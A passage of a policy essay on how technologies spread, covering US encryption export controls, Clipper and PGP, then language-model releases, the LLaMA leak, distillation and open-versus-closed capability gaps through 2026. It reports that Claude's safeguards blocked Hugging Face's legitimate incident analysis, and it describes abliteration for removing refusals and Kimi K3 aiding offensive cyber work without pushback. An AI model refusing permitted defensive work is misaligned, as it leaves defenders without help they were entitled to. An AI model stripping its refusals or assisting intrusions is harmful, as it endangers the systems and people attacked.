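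The controls kept strong encryption out of widely used American products, which probably left a great deal of ordinary traffic unencrypted, or weakly encrypted, for several extra years. A determined foreign government or criminal could still get strong encryption, but most people use whatever comes with their software. The delay was useful to the NSA, which mostly collected foreign communications.

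In 1996 a National Research Council panel published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, a study that Congress had requested. McCullagh (1996) reported in *Fight-Censorship Dispatch #11* that the panel opposed any restrictions on domestic use of cryptography and recommended relaxing the export rules. But the panel warned in the study that ending the export controls would not by itself guarantee American companies a market abroad.

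### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed, as a compromise, that manufacturers put a government-designed chip called Clipper into telephones. Clipper used an 80-bit cipher, much stronger than DES, but each chip also had a built-in key, split between two government agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted so that only someone with both halves of the built-in key could read it. Police with a warrant could obtain the halves and listen.

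The administration was therefore willing to spread strong encryption as long as the government could still decrypt it. Civil-liberties groups did not trust the agencies with the keys, and the cipher was classified, so most outside experts could not examine it. Foreign customers had reason not to buy a telephone that the American government could tap. Clipper was also voluntary, so careful criminals could use other encryption.

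In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the part of the system meant for the police. A receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to check that the block of data was genuine. There are only 65,536 possible checksums, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took less than an hour, and then talk with strong encryption that the police couldn't unlock. Blaze's attack was embarrassing, but Clipper would probably have failed anyway for lack of customers. The administration kept proposing other schemes to give the government access to keys, none of which caught on.

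### How the controls failed

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished his e-mail encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), in 1991. He hurried because a Senate bill stated that communications companies should ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed. He gave the program away, friends put it on American computer networks that June, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether he had violated the export rules, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

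PGP was a deliberate release, because Zimmermann wrote the program and chose to publish it, although the government objected and the owners of the RSA patent complained that he had no licence. He released a finished tool rather than a secret, since the workings of RSA had been public since 1977. No popular free program of this kind had appeared in the fourteen years since then. Other people were working on standards for encrypted e-mail, so Zimmermann perhaps brought such a program forward by a year or two. Programmers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the next version, which replaced his own weak cipher with a Swiss one.

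Rivest designed RC4, a fast cipher, in 1987, and his company licensed it to software makers while keeping the method secret. In September 1994 somebody anonymously posted source code for it to a mailing list, and people with licensed copies confirmed that the code gave the same results as theirs. Nobody has established who posted it, or whether that person had the original code or worked it out from a licensed program. It was a leak in either case, because the company lost its trade secret against its will. The leak had little effect on the government's controls, since equally good ciphers were already public.

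Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle that turned a hash function, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint, into a cipher. The government didn't restrict hash functions, but the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeal court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but then withdrew its decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before they could decide, so Bernstein never got a final ruling on whether the government may restrict the publication of code.

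The new rules, issued on 14 January 2000, let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single government review, and let programmers post open source code if they notified the government. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the change as the result of a long struggle between the government and the computer industry, which regarded it as a victory. By then an activist group had built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours, so it was hard to argue that American businesses should make do with weak keys.

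This was a lapse of control, since officials chose not to keep the old rules when they could have. Foreign competition and industry lobbying probably mattered most, because the controls were costing American companies sales while stopping fewer and fewer of their intended targets. The *Bernstein* case also meant that judges might strike down the rules on terms worse for the government.

### Is openness a weapon?

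In *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Kantrowitz (1989) used the quarrel over cryptography to argue that secrecy does a society more harm than good. He took the title from Niels Bohr and defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepted that openness also helps adversaries, so his claim is about its net effect on military technology during a long peacetime rivalry.

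One of his reasons is that science progresses by trying new ideas and eliminating errors, and an outsider with a strange idea can rarely persuade a secret hierarchy to listen. Some errors are "cherished", meaning that correcting them would embarrass powerful people or lose them money. Critics can attack these errors in journals when science is open, but in a secret project the outcome depends on political strength. His other reason is that officials learn to use secrecy corruptly, to hide waste and defeat rivals, and the habit spreads. He thought this corruption takes time to develop, so secrecy can work well in an emergency. He believed it worked well in the Second World War because new organisations had not yet learned to abuse it.

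Kantrowitz also thought the NSA's complaints supported his argument. Inman had warned that a handful of academics might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz argued that if those countries' secret programmes could miss what a few outsiders would find, America's could too. He proposed cheap, unclassified research programmes, kept separate from the secret ones, to warn the government about weaknesses.

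The double invention gives him some support, and the DES affair fits his worries about accountability. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's proof to a practical system, while academics took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's proposal to RSA. Cocks needed half an hour once somebody told him about the problem, which suggests the main obstacle was that few number theorists knew of it. On DES, Inman in 1979 publicly called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it, although the agency had pressed for a shorter key.

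But GCHQ still found the ideas first, after decades of secret work, which counts against the claim that secret organisations inevitably decay. The NSA had a longer lead in differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, disclosed in 1994 that IBM had known about the method by 1974 and had kept it secret after talking to the agency. Academics published it only in 1990. Private companies also develop many products in secret without obvious decay, although Kantrowitz could answer that companies have to compete in the market.

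A more moderate alternative is selective disclosure, in which people share information in ways that help defenders more than attackers. Those who hold the information should publish it if attackers already have it or couldn't use it. Otherwise they might tell only those who can fix the problem, as researchers often do when they warn a software company about a flaw before announcing it. This seems better as a general rule than either complete openness or routine secrecy, but it requires the holders to know who would benefit. In 1977 Inman mistakenly thought that hardly anyone except governments and drug dealers wanted encryption, so he would have disclosed very little under this rule.

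### What encryption cost and what it protected

Law enforcement officials had a serious case for controls. Judges can authorise wiretaps and searches, but a warrant is of little use if the police can't read what they obtain. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*, which was unsympathetic to controls, reports that officials considered tight regulation necessary to stop terrorists, drug dealers and other criminals from hiding their activities. Strong encryption protects guilty and innocent people equally well. A system that gave access only to honest police officers would have been very valuable, but nobody knew how to build one.

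The damage came more slowly than officials had feared. Inman later said that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected, because for years there was hardly any demand outside governments. Hellman added that people who do use strong encryption often make mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages. American courts reported 22 wiretaps in 2000 in which police encountered encryption, and it did not stop them from reading the messages in any of these. In 2016 it stopped them in about 100 of more than 3,000 wiretaps. These counts understate the problem, since they leave out locked phones and cases where investigators did not bother to seek a wiretap. The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reported that Robert Hannigan, then the agency's director, was asking technical experts in industry to help with encryption used by criminals.

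The benefits are harder to count but almost certainly larger. Public-key cryptography protects card payments, bank transfers, software updates and most web traffic. The BBC's *Geeks v government* suggests that if the NSA had silenced the academics in 1977, it might have prevented the internet as we know it. That seems exaggerated, because others, some of them outside American jurisdiction, would probably have found the same ideas within a few years. Keeping controls on commercial products for longer could have done more harm, since online shops depend on ordinary customers already having encryption.

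After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he could decide again, he would instead ask how quickly the academics could make encryption available to protect companies' information as well as the government's. The old export controls also left a security problem. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys that companies had added to comply, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

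## Language models, 2019–2026: staged release, leaked weights, replication and distillation

The essential part of a large language model is a file of billions of numbers called weights. One model that leaked in 2023 has 65 billion of them, and copying its file takes an hour or two on a fast connection. The State Department let Phil Karn export ciphers in a printed book, which foreign readers could type in, but typing in that model's weights would take about 2,000 years at one number a second. Since 2019 developers have published some of these files and lost control of others, and outsiders have trained models that were nearly as good.

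### What a copied file gives away

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training software repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the text that actually came next more probable. Training can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, but the result is only a file, and the program that does the arithmetic is short and usually public.

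If a developer keeps a model's weights on its own computers, customers can send in text and get answers back without having the weights. This arrangement, called structured access, lets the developer watch for misuse, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options by publishing the weights. Every copy is as good as the original and works without contacting the developer. After people discovered that the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 could generate child sexual abuse material, its publisher withdrew it, but according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, it still circulates widely.

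Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this, because anyone who has the weights can change them to remove the refusals. One popular method, abliteration, finds a pattern in the model's internal calculations that is associated with refusing and removes it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

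Some people who have the file can't run it on their own equipment. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, describes one setup that needs 64 or more specialised chips. But people without such equipment can rent time on a copy from a hosting company, and the developer can't control that either.

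### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text on almost any subject, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. The company published a paper and a small version of the model, but held back the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It then released the larger versions one at a time, which became known as staged release.

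| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
| --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI used the time between releases to look for misuse and to let selected universities study the larger versions. Cornell researchers asked people to rate how credible the model's writing was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so releasing the full version added little to the danger of fake news. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

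In August OpenAI reported having spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size copy. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published one. They had no previous experience with language models. They rebuilt the training data from the description in OpenAI's paper, adapted another group's public code, and used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. They argued that anyone with bad intentions could do the same, and that publishing would help people who wanted to detect machine-written text.

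Another student had already faced the same choice and decided not to publish. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had trained a full-size replica and would release it. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others, because he did not want to undermine the first attempt by an AI company to set a norm of caution. His replica also turned out to be much worse than the original. One other group's disagreement was enough to make his restraint irrelevant, as with Joliot-Curie's refusal in 1939.

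The final release in November did not advance public access under the lead-time rule, because an equivalent model had been public for 75 days. Withholding the full model in February had delayed public access by about six months. It's unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. GPT-2 was probably too weak to be very dangerous, since its text drifted off topic after a few paragraphs, and no wave of abuse followed once anyone could download it. OpenAI could fairly reply that it didn't know this in February, and that it was testing a procedure it might need later.

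### What it took to copy GPT-3

OpenAI never published the weights of the next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. It described the model in a paper in May 2020 and began selling structured access the next month. This let OpenAI cut off abusive users and earn money.

In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier examined nine GPT-3-like models to see how the ability to make them had spread. He knew of none whose weights outsiders could get directly until Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022. Two months later BigScience, an international group of researchers, published BLOOM for anyone to download. People who wanted the weights of a model like GPT-3 therefore had to wait about two years after OpenAI's model. OpenAI's lead over other leading companies was much shorter, and Google and DeepMind had trained better models in the meantime.

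Cottier found that developers nearly always published their models' structure and hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training, such as how fast the weights change. Finding good settings takes expensive trial runs. Developers were more protective of their code, data and weights. Five of the nine models came without training code, and only one with its full training data. He then estimated how much time or money each kind of information saved, or would have saved, the people trying to copy GPT-3.

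| Information | Who benefits | Best guess | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperparameters (published) | Anyone copying GPT-3 | 8% of the computing cost, or $440,000 | 1–20% |
| Hyperparameters (published) | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |
| Training code (withheld) | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Training code (withheld) | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Large dataset and code to process it (not available) | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

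EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had co-founded, began work on its code in December 2020 and published GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth the size of GPT-3, in February 2022. By Cottier's figures, having OpenAI's code and a ready dataset would have saved the group about three of those fourteen months. The rest of the time went on other work, much of it done by part-time volunteers, and the group still lacked the computing power to train a full-size copy. Meta had experienced engineers and plenty of chips, so it needed the code less.

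These are one researcher's guesses, with wide intervals, but their relative sizes seem plausible. They resemble the history of nuclear weapons, where a written design was no substitute for factories. Cottier also thought that publishing an old model's weights hardly helps the leading developers train a better one, though it helps others find new uses for it.

Cottier observed that secrecy also provoked people into publishing. The OPT-175B and BLOOM teams both complained that a few companies controlled access to large models, and presented their own releases as a remedy. If OpenAI had published GPT-3, these groups would have had less reason to spend millions of dollars replicating it. Cottier expected this reaction to continue for at least five years, because some developer would probably stay within a year of the frontier and want to share its models. Four years later, that forecast looks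 good. He also correctly predicted that the leading companies would publish less.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta said the second smallest beat GPT-3 on most tests. It published the code for running the models but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that forbade commercial use.

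On 3 March, one week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. They used a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Another person proposed adding the link to Meta's instructions page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. Meta had some copies taken down, but too many people already had the files to stop them spreading. Within days, a Bulgarian programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop.

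This was clearly a leak, and it resulted from how Meta shared the weights. Each approved researcher received a complete file, so one careless recipient was enough to defeat the restriction. The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer released a version of an older model without permission.

The LLaMA leak probably gave the public such a model about three months early. At the end of May 2023, a government institute in the United Arab Emirates published Falcon-40B, which was roughly as good as the best LLaMA model, although people disputed the comparison. Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

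Meta became the leading American advocate of open weights after the leak, which may not have been the cause but did teach Meta something. Thousands of programmers improved LLaMA for free, and in May a Google engineer argued in a memo, which also leaked, that Meta was the clear winner because their work was based on its design. The leak also produced no visible disaster, which must have weakened the position of anyone inside Meta who argued for caution.

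But Meta was already moving toward open release. Nine months before LLaMA, it had offered OPT to researchers and smaller versions of OPT to everybody. It also had commercial reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors in April 2023 that Meta benefits when the rest of the industry adopts its tools, and Meta had little revenue to lose because it didn't sell access to models. Nor could the leak have forced Meta to release Llama 2, a new model whose weights nobody outside the company had and which Meta could have kept private.

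Publishing weights was already attractive to Meta, and the leak most likely made the decision easier and perhaps somewhat earlier. Zuckerberg used failed containment to justify openness in July 2024, when he wrote that foreign spies could easily steal a model that fits on a thumb drive, but by then Meta had been publishing its best models for a year. Meta changed its policy when its interests changed, and in April 2026 it launched its new model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights.

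### Why the followers publish

Most of the important open releases since 2025 either came from companies that were behind their competitors or were not their owners' best models. The companies have given reasons for publishing these models, and outsiders have suggested other reasons.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given his reasons for publishing models in an interview the previous summer. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage in a fast-changing field, that DeepSeek's real strength was its team, and that publishing helps attract talented people who want respect for their work. Many American commentators inferred that DeepSeek also wanted to undercut its rivals' prices, or was serving the Chinese government's aims. Undercutting rivals is a plausible motive for any company trying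 to catch up, and a government motive is difficult to check, but Liang's own explanation is enough to account for the release.

OpenAI's response seems easier to interpret. Days after R1 appeared, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. On 5 August it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It said it wanted to widen access and provide an American alternative based on democratic values. It had delayed the release for more safety tests, in which staff trained the model to be as harmful as they could. But OpenAI kept its lead, launching the more capable GPT-5 as a closed model two days later. GPT-5 scores 150 on a capabilities index that Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles from many tests, and the larger gpt-oss model scores about 141.

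Kimi K3 came much closer to the frontier. The Chinese company Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one comparison of front-end coding, and that it shook American policymakers who had been reassured by estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Moonshot said the model still trailed the top American ones overall.

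This was in effect a staged release with an eleven-day gap, during which the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. They published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed quotes their finding that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone directed it and gave it a way into the network. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive operations. Moonshot published the weights anyway. The testers had no say in that decision, whereas OpenAI had meant its pauses in 2019 to inform its next step.

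Another Chinese company, Z.ai, followed in August with GLM-5.3. Observers have mostly had to infer why Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models. One likely reason is that foreign customers who wouldn't send confidential data to a server in China can run an open model on their own machines. Open models also attract users more easily than revenue. Mozilla, which advocates open models, found that eight of the ten models developers used most on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, in August 2026 were open-weight. But in mid-2025, closed models took 96% of the revenue there, according to Tom's Hardware.

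Meta published a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and a larger one, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark Open model* (2026), Meta said the larger model had passed the company's own release criteria and had received extra safety training because outsiders can modify it. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports Zuckerberg's argument that a few companies should not control advanced AI. An editorial in The Indian Express instead inferred that Meta wanted to regain lost ground and make American models the default choice for developers. The newspaper cited a coding test on which three Chinese models still beat Muse Spark Open.

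The order of events supports the newspaper's account more than Zuckerberg's. Meta had kept Muse Spark closed for 190 days, and *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the company had announced two stronger closed models three days before the open release. A company whose main concern was concentrated power would have published those stronger models. Zuckerberg may still be sincere about his stated reason, but it wasn't enough to make him give up a commercial lead.

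### Learning from someone else's answers

An outsider can also learn from a closed model without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce the same ones. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the words *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

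−Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to each next word. The sum is small when the student would probably have written what the teacher wrote.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, to train six smaller models, all of which it published. In March 2023 a Stanford group trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model. The whole project cost under $600, and the result behaved a lot like the OpenAI model on simple requests. But a student model copies its teacher's style more easily than its knowledge, and a much smaller student can't match its teacher on hard problems.

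OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the accounts sent repetitive requests aimed at Claude's best abilities, such as coding and reasoning. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its launch.

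Anthropic based the attributions on network addresses, payment and account details, and information from other companies. Outsiders can't verify the attributions because Anthropic did not publish the underlying data. The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' requests for comment. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier claim by OpenAI, in January 2025, that it had evidence of distillation. DeepSeek told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the web pages in its training data might well have contained text generated by those models.

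Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation has helped. If the 16 million exchanges averaged a thousand words each, they would total 16 billion words, a tiny share of the trillions in a large model's training data. However, the last stage of training, which teaches a model how to reason and carry out tasks, uses far less data, and good examples are valuable there. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are fewer than a fifth of the examples DeepSeek used for its own small models, so they can hardly be the main reason for its success. Anthropic attributes far more exchanges to MiniMax, which is more worrying.

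In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. Closed models refuse many hacking requests, so their output contains few good answers to train on. This is plausible, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into training on hacking tasks, and the test results fit either explanation.

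Distillation against a company's wishes resembles a leak because outsiders take something valuable that the company tried to restrict, but the weights stay with the company, and it sells the answers itself. It also resembles independent rediscovery because the outsiders need their own chips, engineers and partly trained model, though it is hardly independent when the company's model answers millions of their questions. In the lead-time rule, distillation is best treated as bringing the rediscovery date *i* forward. It can do so only once outsiders can use the company's model, so a company that wanted to prevent distillation entirely would have to give up selling its model.

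### How many months behind?

Several groups have measured how long open models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind, or 8 points on its index, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. Epoch AI calculated the gap for each day by taking the best open model available and finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than it.

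The size of the gap depends on what counts as "clearly better". Because a model's score is uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times on random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open model's original score to be higher, the gap rose to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. Both would make the true gap larger.

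AISI measured hacking ability directly by giving models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including one on a corporate network that takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

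The range is a little too favourable to DeepSeek V4-Pro, because the model did worse on the corporate network than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. These attacks also omit human defenders, and a model that gets stuck may lack persistence rather than hacking skill. Still, an attack on a real company is more like the long exercise than the short ones.

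Other estimates of the general gap vary more. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a gap twice Epoch AI's estimate, for one model on CAISI's own combined measure. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch AI has a newer estimate for hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found GLM-5.3 to be the best open model.

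The newest general figures come from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published on 3 December. Raschka counted the days from the release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score on a single index to the day each open model's weights became public. By this method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it appeared, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on 4 November, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

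| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best open model each day, January–May 2026, many tests | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, combined measure | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
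| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

The gap is smallest on the day an open model comes out, then grows by a day every day until another open model scores higher or closed models stop improving. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, slipped from 64 to 93 days behind in a month. Raschka measures the gap on release day, whereas Epoch AI averages it over time, so the last row does not show that the gap halved during 2026. A three-month gap on an ordinary day in December is perhaps a slight improvement on Epoch AI's four months in the spring, but the tests also differ, so nobody can be sure the gap changed.

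All the measurements start when a closed model goes on sale, so they understate the developer's own lead, which may be months longer. The open models that individuals can run are also weaker than the table suggests. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on one widely used index, and the best that fits on a single server scored 10 points below.

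A steady average could also hide a large jump. AISI warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that showed some of the biggest advances in hacking it had seen. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

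### Keeping the strongest hackers inside

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a few dozen companies and other organisations that maintain important software. The model had found serious flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic wanted to give these organisations time to fix them. OpenAI also used selective disclosure when it gave vetted defenders a version of one of its models that refused fewer security requests.

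Bloomberg reported that month that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day of its announcement, apparently through a contractor's access. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. On this account the users reached the service but not the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out, which Meta could not do after LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023. There is no public confirmation that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model from its developer.

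Restrictions can also hamper defenders who are not on the approved list. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use Claude to analyse the attack, but its safeguards misclassified their work as hacking and blocked it. According to CBS News, they used open-weight models instead. Incidents like this are a good argument for better vetting, and they help explain why more than 70 companies signed a letter that month defending open weights.

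In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption while testing unreleased models. They said the public was in no immediate danger. They had told the American government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or the exact dates. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

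Two companies made similar discoveries within months of each other, so a third could probably do so before long. The announcement will help other researchers, who now know there is something to find, much as Soviet physicists did when American papers on fission stopped appearing. The companies presumably judged that they had to accept this risk, because nobody would hurry to replace an encryption system without being told it was weak. They are moving their own systems to newer methods by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

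Outsiders might be able to steal such findings instead of rediscovering them. According to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported days before the announcement that both companies' security was at or slightly below the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That is enough to stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. If the report is right, the governments best able to exploit such findings are also the outsiders most likely to steal them.

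## What each reading implies for releasing frontier AI

People who disagree about why technologies spread also tend to disagree about what a company should do with a new frontier model. Those who see wide access as a choice want developers to choose more carefully. Those who blame lost control want better security. Those who think outsiders will soon have an equally good model either want to use the remaining time to prepare or see little point in waiting. Each of these policies works better against some outsiders than others.

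### Choosing who gets a model, and when

If the public has a technology because its holders released it, a developer is responsible for what follows from a release. The developer can release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or offer structured access and keep the weights private. Staging is useful only if the developer is willing to stop partway, since it can't take back a version it has already published.

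*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) combines these methods in a tiered scheme, in which developers may share a model more openly if they can show that doing so is safe. Most models would stay free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives medical data only to approved users. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and the tests. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

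The tier for credentialed researchers resembles how Meta released LLaMA, whose weights leaked within a week. Stricter checks on applicants would reduce this risk, but every approved researcher would still hold a complete copy of the weights. The sandbox seems safer because it doesn't give people a copy they could pass on, though it rules out some research that needs the weights.

A careful developer also has to consider what other developers release. In 2025 Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4 closed and warned that the model might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile published an updated R1 that, according to Özcan and colleagues, scored higher on general benchmarks. They concede that these benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous. But if it was equally dangerous, Anthropic's caution did little to keep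 the ability from the public.

### Why the least cautious developer decides

This is the problem that Bostrom and his co-authors call the unilateralist's curse, which also defeated Szilard's pact in 1939. Suppose that ten developers can each publish a model with some dangerous ability, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If only one developer had the model, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%. With ten developers deciding independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

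1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Nobody in this example is reckless or selfish. The result resembles an auction, whose winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

The figure would be lower if the developers made the same mistakes, for example because they relied on the same safety tests. If their errors were identical, ten developers would be no more likely to publish than one. Commercial pressure would raise the figure, since a company behind its rivals may want to publish even if it recognises the danger.

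One remedy is for each developer to treat the others' restraint as evidence of danger. If nine competent rivals have examined a risk and held back, the tenth should consider whether it has missed something. But AI companies also hold back models to make money, so their restraint is weak evidence. Daniel Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that private incentives can distort the decision either way. Closed access protects a company's subscription revenue even if it does nothing for security, while an open release can win users and leave other people to bear the harm from misuse. A shared test before release would be more informative than guessing at rivals' motives, but it would have to cover every developer close to the frontier.

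### Security first

If technologies usually spread because their holders lose control of them, deciding not to publish a model does little to prevent its spread until the developer can protect its weights. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

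RAND's scale of five security levels runs from stopping amateurs to stopping the most capable governments. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the top level as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by an institution whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. According to an estimate in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. The *Financial Times* report of December 2026 suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic had not gone much further. Both are outside estimates, but they give little reason to think that a company could stop a determined intelligence service from stealing a model.

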